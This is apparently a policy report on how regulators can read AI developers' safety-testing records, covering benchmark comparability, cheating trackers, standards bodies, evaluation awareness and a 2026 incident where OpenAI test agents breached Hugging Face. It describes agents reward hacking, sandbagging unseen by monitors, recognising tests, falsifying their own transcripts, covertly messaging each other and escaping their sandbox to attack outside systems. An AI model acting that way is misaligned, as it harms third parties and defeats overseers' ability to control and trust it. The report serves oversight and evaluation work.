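Larkfield can repair the series by running the old model on the new networks:

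| Model | Old networks | New networks |
|---|---|---|
| L4 (2027) | 50% | 5% |
| L5 (2028) | 98% | 30% |
| L6 (2029) | Not tested | 45% |

The right-hand column shows steady growth. It also suggests a new threshold of about 5%, since L4 scored exactly at the old threshold and scores 5% on the harder test. Larkfield would need a working copy of L4 to run the harder test on it, which is another reason to keep the weights of released models. The two thresholds would match only approximately, because the new networks may require different skills.

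In practice, series like this are also interrupted when tests change. The 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* added more complex hacking scenarios and a new experiment on deception. Gray Swan's test of hidden instructions is already at version 2.0. Both changes may be improvements, and keeping a test unchanged to protect the series would be worse, because a saturated test produces the same result every year. When a company retires a test, a regulator should ask it to run the old and new tests together for one year and explain what happened to the threshold.

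### Checking a company against its own method

Without common tests, a regulator can still check whether a company did what it said it would. If Ashby promises in its framework to make one attempt on each of 40 named networks, with the safeguards off and a threshold of 50%, an inspector can check the logs against these terms. The inspector can also see whether Ashby made ten attempts and reported only the one that suited it. The state laws require large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a mismatch could break the law.

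Judging a company against its own framework gives it a reason to promise little. An inspector can check whether a company made the ten attempts its framework specifies, but a commitment to "appropriate testing" is almost impossible to break. A regulator who looked only for broken promises would therefore find most of them at the companies with the clearest rules.

When developers' results aren't comparable, a regulator can still compare their methods. A table with one row per developer could show the number of attempts allowed, the state of the safeguards, the hours spent on elicitation and the score that would trigger action. If Ashby were the only one of six developers that allowed a single attempt, an official could ask why without knowing whose model was more dangerous. The official could also see which companies had no test for a risk that the others took seriously.

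### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan launched a tracker on December 1, 2026, for which its own staff, rather than the developers, write the tests. They keep the questions private so that they stay out of training data, and they run the tests on each new model. They have published 17 benchmarks (sets of test tasks with a common score) and reports on 78 models.

One benchmark measures how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. According to Faisal, it has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it. Gray Swan has tested 20 models this way.

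| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Every model faced the same scenarios and the same definition of cheating, so the choice of test can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% the way the number of attempts explained the gap between Ashby and Corwen. A gap of 62 percentage points is also far too large to be chance. Regulators could not have learned of it from the developers' own reports. In the table, Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a developer's reputation is a poor substitute for testing each model.

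Small gaps between scores are much less informative. The error range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gemini 4 Neon's score of 8.0% is just outside that range but has its own error range, so the order of the two models is uncertain. The test has only 25 scenarios, and a different selection could easily change the middle of the ranking.

The ranking also covers only cheating. Google's newest models were among the strongest on the test of hidden instructions, so a regulator who used the cheating score as a general measure of safety would misjudge them. The cheating score doesn't measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon, either.

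Even for cheating, a low score may not predict how agents behave in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% did when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A model's rate of cheating therefore depends partly on how the agents around it behave, and developers have to choose which agents to include in a test.

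Other testers have found cheating where Gray Swan found little. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in a British government study broke the rules of hacking challenges, yet models from those two companies have the seven lowest rates on Gray Swan's list. Both results can be right, because the British tests used different tasks and included an older model, GPT-5.4, and a model that sometimes tries to cheat can still have a low overall rate. Results also depend on how cheating is defined and detected. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, asks readers to treat its own cheating figures as detections by its current tool, not as an absolute claim about any model.

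Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to developers. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it offers them findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". Its co-founder Zico Kolter also leads the OpenAI board committee that has the final say on releasing new models, including the original Astra, according to *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), from the Chinese outlet CNMO科技. An OpenAI model came first in the ranking, which is not evidence of bias, but outsiders can't rule bias out by reading the questions because they are secret. A regulator who wants to rely on the ranking should have someone without such ties inspect the scenarios in confidence.

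The tracker is most useful for helping regulators decide what to ask developers. If a developer reported that cheating was very rare but the tracker showed a rate of 50%, an official would know which test file to request. But the tracker covers only released models, so it can't replace the developer's tests when deciding whether to release a model.

### Who is writing common standards

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, is now listed on NIST's website as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) explains that the federal government now says "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISSI's job is to help industry develop voluntary standards and to test models under voluntary agreements, so it can't order Ashby to allow ten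 attempts.

Its published work is mostly advice on method. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide that was open for comment until March 31, 2026, starts from the observation that consistent practices for valid and reproducible tests "are only beginning to emerge". A companion NIST publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, covers the statistics of benchmark results. The newest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers uplift, meaning how much a model improves what people can do, as in Anthropic's trial. NIST published it on November 24, and the public can comment until February 22, 2027.

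In July 2026 NIST went beyond advice and launched an evaluation service with common data, metrics and scoring, and with test data that developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. This would solve much of the Ashby and Corwen problem. But the service covers only selected subjects, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, with language processing among those NIST plans to add later. It also measures performance rather than danger.

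In August 2026, the White House announced its own framework for evaluating what frontier models can do, but decided not to publish it, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Officials in California or New York who wanted to align their own expectations with the federal ones would therefore be unable to consult it.

Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols" that reflect the state of the art. No such protocol exists for most dangerous abilities, so the EU's code of practice lets each company choose its own tests, provided they meet quality requirements such as validity and reproducibility. The Act allows companies to rely on the code until a European standard replaces it.

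International standards bodies have concentrated on how organisations manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for governing AI work but doesn't specify which tests to run or how to score them. Larkfield could therefore be certified under it without changing its 40 practice networks or fixing its faulty script. Auditors also lack agreed standards for frontier AI.

Government AI institutes in several countries cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025 and reached what NIST (2026) called a preliminary consensus on good practice, published in February with a list of open questions. In July the network published a best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers how to define the aim of an evaluation and choose tests to match,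 but doesn't bind companies or governments.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, also publishes guidance on testing for dangerous abilities. Its members know the most about how these tests work in practice and would have to comply with any standard, so regulators have good reason to consult them, but not to let them write it alone.

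Demand for comparable evidence extends beyond Western governments. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report by a largely Chinese group with British and European contributors, makes coordinated safety evaluation the first of its five proposals. Its survey of 24 countries found that most had reasonable institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance.

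### The case against standardising early

Tests go out of date faster than committees can agree on them. If the time horizons that METR measures keep doubling every 3.6 months, a test that took two years to agree on would be used on models with time horizons about 100 times as long as those its drafters had studied. Larkfield can replace 40 practice networks in a few weeks, but an official standard may take years to amend. Until then, every company would have to report a score that no longer means anything.

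Companies also train their models to do well on tests that matter to them. A developer could train its model on scenarios similar to those in a cheating test until it cheated less on the test, without changing how it behaves elsewhere. For a test of dangerous knowledge, the developer could teach the model to refuse anything that resembles the official questions. Outsiders would struggle to notice either practice. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Vishwarupe and colleagues cite, no major developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

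The most serious objection to requiring one official test is that it could miss risks nobody has thought of yet. A company that has passed the test has less reason to look further, and if all companies run the same test, they all miss the same problems. For example, a standard for cheating written around single agents would have passed models that cheat readily in a group. Tests that companies design themselves are hard to compare, but because they vary, one of the companies may find a new problem.

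Feakins and colleagues draw on older industries, where safety cases like the Nimrod's belong to a style of regulation in which the state sets a goal and the operator argues how its particular system meets it. They criticise a proposal to turn such arguments for AI into hard standards, because that would give up the flexibility that made safety cases worth borrowing. They are right about the flexibility, but it also makes an operator's argument harder to judge without similar systems to compare. A nuclear inspector can draw on decades of experience with similar reactors, while an AI regulator has a handful of companies that measure different things.

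Supporters of standards have good answers to some of this. One is to standardise the reporting and leave the tests alone, as the STREAM checklist does for chemical and biological tests. A rule that every company must publish both its one-attempt and its ten-attempt score would have exposed the difference between Ashby and Corwen, and it would work equally well for new tests. Rules on crashed runs, error ranges and what counts as cheating would help in the same way. NIST's researchers have called for common methods of finding and preventing cheating in evaluations for similar reasons.

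Hidden questions reduce training towards the test, and both NIST and Gray Swan use them. But a developer can still guess the style of a test from its published description, and a question is no longer entirely secret once it has passed through a company's servers. Whoever holds the questions must also be independent and technically skilled enough for both the companies and the regulator to accept the results.

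A small set of shared tests would let regulators make some comparisons between companies without forcing them all into the same testing program. An outside body could maintain 30 scenarios, run them on every frontier model with the same number of attempts, and replace ten each year. The other twenty would carry over, so regulators could compare results across years. Each company would continue to run its own tests, and would have to explain any large difference between those results and its results on the shared tests.

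The core would work better if no legal duty depended directly on its score. Companies would have a strong reason to train towards those 30 scenarios if they had to reach a fixed pass mark, and a weaker one if the score only led an official to request the full test file. Hacking and cheating are the obvious subjects to start with, since outside bodies already test many models for them. For chemical and biological weapons, a government institute would have to hold the questions, and regulators would probably have to make do with common reporting rules for longer.

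## How can testing records mislead a regulator?

A shared set of tests would let a regulator compare Larkfield with its rivals, but every company could still look safer than it is. The crashed servers in the L4 test left traces that a careful reader could find. It is harder to detect a problem when every file is genuine and every calculation is right, yet the regulator still misjudges the model. Better records help a lot when a company has left tests out of the file, but very little when the model recognised the test and behaved differently because of it.

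### Tests that never reach the file

Testing records can mislead a regulator because they don't show which tests were never run. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 post from the blogger behind AI Lab Watch, reviewed developers' reports. Meta had announced that it tested its Llama 4 models for help with biological weapons and hacking, but it published no results. Amazon had described a little testing of its Nova models, also without results, and other companies had apparently run no such tests. When no results are published, an outsider can't tell whether a company hid a bad result or never ran the test.

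A company can also repeat a test and keep the result it likes. With even odds on each sound network, a fair repeat of the L4 test has about a 43% chance of falling below the threshold. If staff run the whole test three times and file only the lowest score, that score will be below the threshold 82% of the time, or 94% with five runs. Most test sessions have some small fault, which a manager can use as a reason to throw out a high score without forging anything. Under the "reasonably possible" clause in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, a rushed team could have argued for leaving the other sessions unrecorded.

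Registering tests in advance would close most of these gaps. Before the first run, Larkfield would send the regulator a dated plan listing the tests, the number of attempts, the faults that would justify dropping a run, and the score that would trigger extra safeguards. Its software would then log every run automatically, including crashed and abandoned ones. An inspector could compare the plan with the log to find any planned test that had no result, and could check each dropped run against a rule the staff wrote before they knew the score. To catch unregistered rehearsals, the inspector would also need usage logs from the computers that ran L4, preferably supplied by a team that had no part in the testing.

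Developers can fairly object that they learn as they test, and that a rigid plan would discourage staff from following up something odd. Reed and colleagues propose a mild version, in which a company would publish an indicative set of results that would substantially raise its estimate of the risk, and could revise the set as it learned more. OpenAI already sets "indicative thresholds" internally, so this would add little work for it. Larkfield's staff could still run as many unplanned tests as they wanted, as long as they labelled and logged them.

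Registration and complete logs would reveal dropped runs and hidden repeats, but not a danger that nobody at the company thought to test for.

### No failures in 300 runs

Suppose Larkfield tests whether L4 deletes files that a user told it to leave alone, and finds no failures in 300 runs. If L4 fails in 1% of such tasks, it still has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of passing all 300 runs. The result is therefore good evidence against failure rates above 1%, but it doesn't rule out a rate of 1%, at which L4 would wrongly delete files in about 10,000 of a million similar uses.

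The rule of thumb for sampling transcripts also applies to test runs. If every run is clean, a regulator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about three divided by the number of runs.

| Runs without a failure | Highest rate still plausible | Failures in a million similar uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

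These are upper limits, and the true rate may well be zero. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several rare failures that a small test would probably have missed. In one simulated research task, the outside testing organisation Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. The table shows the chance that a 300-run test would miss each problem, if the observed rate is the true one.

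| What testers found in Astra | Observed rate | Chance that 300 runs show nothing |
|---|---|---|
| False data labels (Apollo Research) | 17 in 10,000 | 60% |
| Simulated attacks on internet targets that the instructions had put out of bounds (UK AI Security Institute) | 2 in 500 | 30% |
| Serious misbehavior in replayed coding tasks (OpenAI) | 34 in 54,218 | 83% |

Extrapolating from 300 runs to a million uses assumes that the uses resemble the test. That assumption is fragile because customers word their instructions in many different ways, and wording can greatly change Astra's behavior. In the Institute's test, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was out of bounds, but in only 0.4% of runs when they explicitly banned it. Wording also appeared to matter in Apollo Research's test, where Astra produced no false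 labels in 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm they would do.

The 10,000 figure could be too low if customers use L4 in stranger ways than the testers did, or too high if the testers picked unusually tempting situations. A regulator also learns much less from 300 near-copies of one scenario than from 300 different ones.

A clean test result can mislead a regulator if the test was narrow. OpenAI planted a "honeypot", a tempting target outside the assigned task, among very hard hacking problems. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI warns that this zero doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use, because the test covered only two planted services.

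If the records give the number of runs and describe the scenarios, an official can quickly work out how much statistical uncertainty remains. Reducing it takes more runs and more varied ones. If a failure must happen less than once in a million uses, testing alone is unlikely to be enough to show that the system meets that limit.

### Low scores from weak testing

When a company wants to show that a model can't do something dangerous, a lazy test gives the answer it hopes for. The AI Lab Watch post gives three examples of scores that rose, or that others had beaten, with better elicitation:

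| Developer and test | Developer's score | With better elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, one set of hacking tests | 5% | 100%, when other researchers redid them |
| Google DeepMind, its only test of AI research skills | About 0.15 | About 0.72, when the company counted several attempts |
| Anthropic, some AI research tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 | 0.51, in earlier tests by METR |

Anthropic's next model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 on those research tasks, 0.03 above Anthropic's score for the old model. METR's methods had raised the old model's score by 0.30. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so some of that gap may have another cause. The blogger also admits choosing the examples because they looked bad, since companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. Meta's test couldn't support its conclusion that its model lacked dangerous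 hacking skills, but the conclusion turned out to be correct even for the model at its best.

Other work suggests that these cases are not isolated. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers describe AI abilities, cites METR's finding that on certain tasks better elicitation changed results much more than a newer model version did. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger text budgets and repeated chances to submit an answer, but still describes its results as a "conservative lower bound" because more elaborate methods might do better.

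A detailed record lets an official see how hard the testers tried. If Larkfield's file shows two days of work on prompts and no extra tools, a low score deserves little trust. Larkfield could also plot L4's score against the number of attempts or the text budget. If the score was still rising when testing stopped, the staff had not found the model's limit. A log of every attempt can occasionally be used to correct the score, but usually someone has to retest the model with better methods.

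A model can score low on a test because it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call "sandbagging". When OpenAI's testers instructed Astra to sandbag, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". The tests don't show that Astra has ever sandbagged without being told to, but if it did, its record might look just like that of a weaker model.

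### Models that recognise a test

In September 2015, US regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected the official laboratory test. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during the test and down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The laboratory records were genuine, and an auditor could have checked every figure in them without finding a problem. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the higher road emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

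Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, but an AI model can become good at spotting tests without anyone intending it, because test questions often look tidier or more contrived than real requests. Researchers call this ability "evaluation awareness".

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) worked with the UK AI Security Institute on the broadest recent measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether the exchange served a practical purpose or measured the model. For each model, they used up to five questions that best brought out its ability. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition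 gives 1.

The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model beat the older ones. The benchmark builds on a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, which used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and found scores of up to 0.83, or 0.95 for tasks in which the model acted as an agent. The two sets of transcripts differ, so comparing the scores doesn't show how much models improved in between.

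These figures also depend on choices that have little to do with the models' ability. Li and colleagues found that all the models judged real conversations written by Claude models to be more lifelike than those by other models. A set of questions chosen for one model could also understate another's score by up to 0.08. The benchmark measures only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it does so unprompted or acts on it.

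To find out whether models think about being tested without being prompted to, developers search the models' written reasoning, usually with another AI model. Apollo Research found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of Astra's test runs at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

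The rate varies greatly with the test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) examined how hints about a user's preferences affect a model's reasoning, and found that the rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. A regulator therefore needs the rate for the specific test a company relies on.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. According to the summary in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues added or removed thoughts about testing in a model's reasoning, and this changed how often the model took covert actions. Aranguri and Bloom found that models that mention being tested often behave more safely. But Knecht and colleagues made similar changes to the reasoning of openly available models and found small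 effects at most. Recognising a test evidently doesn't always change a model's behaviour, and nobody can yet predict when it will.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make it look worse than it is. During the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacked only because it had worked out that nothing was real, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do in a real environment. The Institute didn't know how far this had influenced Astra and was running further experiments. It noted that in earlier incidents, models from other developers had gone beyond their permitted limits after wrongly deciding that parts of a real environment were simulated.

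Developers most often check whether a model is thinking about being tested by reading its reasoning, but this finds only what the model writes down. Astra writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessor and has more control over what it writes. In reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, it followed instructions about style or content, such as avoiding certain words, 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI calls reasoning about grading or oversight outside the task "metagaming" and warns that it may not stay readable as training continues. If metagaming appears less often in the written reasoning, the model could therefore be thinking less about tests or just writing less about them.

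Researchers can also look inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to separate test prompts from real ones. Its AUROC was above 0.7 at the best point in each of the six models examined. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models rarely get.

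Another approach is to make tests more like real work. In its deployment simulation, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Astra continue from there while another AI model imitated the tools. A judge shown the original and the replay side by side picked the replay as the real one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra produced 34 serious flags, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

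Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Expressed awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, though unexpressed awareness still might.

Testers have sometimes responded to models' awareness of being tested by claiming less. After three days with Astra, Apollo Research concluded that the model's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic decided not to publish Claude Haiku 4.5's full results from a set of extreme scenarios because the model had so often remarked that they looked like tests. When Apollo Research couldn't rule out that awareness had lowered Claude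 Sonnet 4.5's deception rates, Anthropic still considered the model safe but called the finding an "urgent sign" that its scenarios had to become more realistic, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025).

More complete test records do little to solve this problem, because a transcript can accurately describe how L4 behaved in a situation it knew was artificial. If each result came with a measure of how often the model recognised that it was being tested, an official would at least know how far to trust it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested both whether four models would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell the tests from real use. Comparing test records with logs of what the model does for its users is the nearest equivalent to testing a car on the road.

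### From a score to "low risk"

Even if a test is sound and the model doesn't detect that it is being tested, the result is only a score, and someone has to turn that score into a statement about risk. *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers from the university institute Stanford HAI, suggests asking what the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. Suppose Larkfield announced that L4 posed a low risk to infrastructure. It tested whether L4 could break into 40 undefended practice networks in five attempts. To support its claim with that test, Larkfield would have to argue that real networks are at least as hard to break into, that attackers wouldn't have better tools, and that half of the networks is the right threshold.

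Companies often leave that argument out. According to the AI Lab Watch post, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly didn't explain their conclusions in spring 2025. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. o3 matched or beat human experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, but OpenAI didn't explain why this put the model just below the danger threshold rather than above it. For one set of three practice networks, Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 had generally done better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of them.

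Caveats can also disappear from one report to the next. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it described one of its biology tests as saturated and said it no longer considered the test valid for ruling out danger. Its report on Claude 4 used the test without repeating this caveat and stated that the models were below the threshold. An official with both reports could notice the omission.

None of the three companies seems to have replied publicly to the post. Reed and colleagues found that no report clearly stated which results would have changed the company's mind. They partly defend this, because testing methods are still developing and a company may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole instead of tying itself to fixed scores. That is reasonable, but the company can still record how it weighed the evidence.

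Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish descriptive claims, such as a refusal rate of 94%, from normative ones, such as "safe enough to release". They write that companies claiming that outside experts found no dangerous help with weapons almost never publish the test protocol or explain the threshold. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for reporting the context of evaluations, found that most reports also omit the testers' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access.

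Safety engineers would expect an explicit argument linking the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for AI safety cases in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, without such an argument. In a file like this, L4's score would appear next to the words "low risk", and a reader could dispute the conclusion but would have no reasoning to examine.

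The dispute over Astra is an example of a more open exchange. OpenAI describes the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the improvement was largest on tests that resembled the Hugging Face break-in. The rate of attacks on the honeypot fell from 55.4% to zero, while the improvement in realistic office work was only two- to threefold. One would expect this pattern if OpenAI had fixed the failures that made the news without changing the underlying tendency.

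The office figures are less damning than the post suggests. With the usual instructions about when to ask for permission, the rate of harmful outcomes fell from 8.0% to 3.0%, which fits the critic's description. Without those instructions, the rate fell from 18.8% to 3.4%, a much larger improvement on tasks that look little like the break-in.

OpenAI revised its system card on September 9, after the post appeared, though it didn't link the changes to any criticism. It added that it had not built training exercises to imitate the honeypot or the incident, although it does penalise cheating in general, and that it wrote several of the tests after training ended. It also stated more prominently that an absence of failures doesn't establish reliability. The added claims about training and test timing answer part of the objection, and an inspector could check them against dated training records.

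Better records can reduce unsupported conclusions by making a company set out each step and keep the evidence for it, but they can't settle how much risk the public should accept. If Larkfield showed convincingly that L4 gives an amateur hacker a 2% chance of breaking into a hospital's network, somebody would still have to decide whether 2% was low.

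## What did preserved records reveal about the incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI models under test got into real computer systems several times, and their developers still had the transcripts. These cases are the best evidence so far on whether preserved records let people work out what went wrong. The transcripts allowed detailed reconstructions, but in several cases nobody read them for months.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

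In July, OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and offline, but the agents found ways to leave one another messages and get online. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI lists several points at which its staff or its tools had noticed something:

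| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know about the board |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
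| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared software service | OpenAI shut the service down, fixed some flaws and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the tests |

On June 27, two weeks before the attack, the responders had the most important facts and had read the evidence correctly, so better records would not have helped much. OpenAI needed a rule to stop the test and tell someone senior after such a finding.

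Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies had to compare their records to establish that they were investigating the same event.

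The clean-up also put evidence at risk. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), rebuilding the shared service in July wiped the agents' first message board, but OpenAI had preserved the old service's storage first. A hurried security team could easily skip that step.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

On July 29, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the resulting report. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, from the research group Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. The three planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, partly because they had noted in their drafts that there were gaps in the data. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of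 free access to OpenAI's models.

The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The investigators could request data from OpenAI but not search its systems themselves, and they could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had closed off access to it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

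The investigators checked whether the set of transcripts was complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it, because many had small gaps. Inspectors could use the same method elsewhere, because it is harder for a company to leave out runs unnoticed if a second record, such as a message board or a network log, refers to them.

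Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

### Why the agents attacked

A week after the disclosure, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarised OpenAI's account that agents had broken in to steal solutions to a test, but the transcripts suggested a stranger motive.

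Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce the expected answers anyway. But they believed an automated scorer would also check how they got each answer and fail them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

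The scorer made no such check. The agents could have handed in the answers they already had and passed.

This motive appeared only in the agents' written reasoning, so Hugging Face could not have found it in its own logs. The agents kept going after they had the answers, so hiding the answers better might not have been enough to stop them. Removing impossible tasks, or letting an agent report that a task is broken, would address the motive more directly.

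The investigators don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12. They also did not study how training had produced the agents' behavior. OpenAI's own analysis, which METR did not check, found that complex cheating and unauthorized messages between agents had both increased during a training run that contributed to the research model.

### Transcripts that the agents had altered

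Many agents wanted to change what their transcripts recorded because they thought the scorer would read them. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All were small, obvious trials, and in the cases the investigators read, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people. More skilful changes would be harder to spot, so the investigators could not rule them out.

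A hash of the test folder would not have revealed these entries, because the agents made them during the run, before anyone could have calculated the hash. Companies therefore need to write logs on systems the model can't reach and keep at least two separate logs to compare.

The amount of text was also a problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at two million each, one person would need about 130,000 hours to read 1,300 of them. The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis but made mistakes. It missed a large amount of data when preparing one draft chart and, in another case, invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and once failed to make clear that an agent's action had been malicious.

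GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. Having a different company's model repeat part of the analysis would have been a useful check.

### What OpenAI kept out of the investigation

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13. That excluded the agents' message boards in May, their takeover of some of OpenAI's own systems later in July, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. Outsiders therefore know in detail why the agents acted as they did, but have only OpenAI's explanation of why the June 27 warning had no effect. A regulator would probably care more about the warning, because it concerns the company's conduct.

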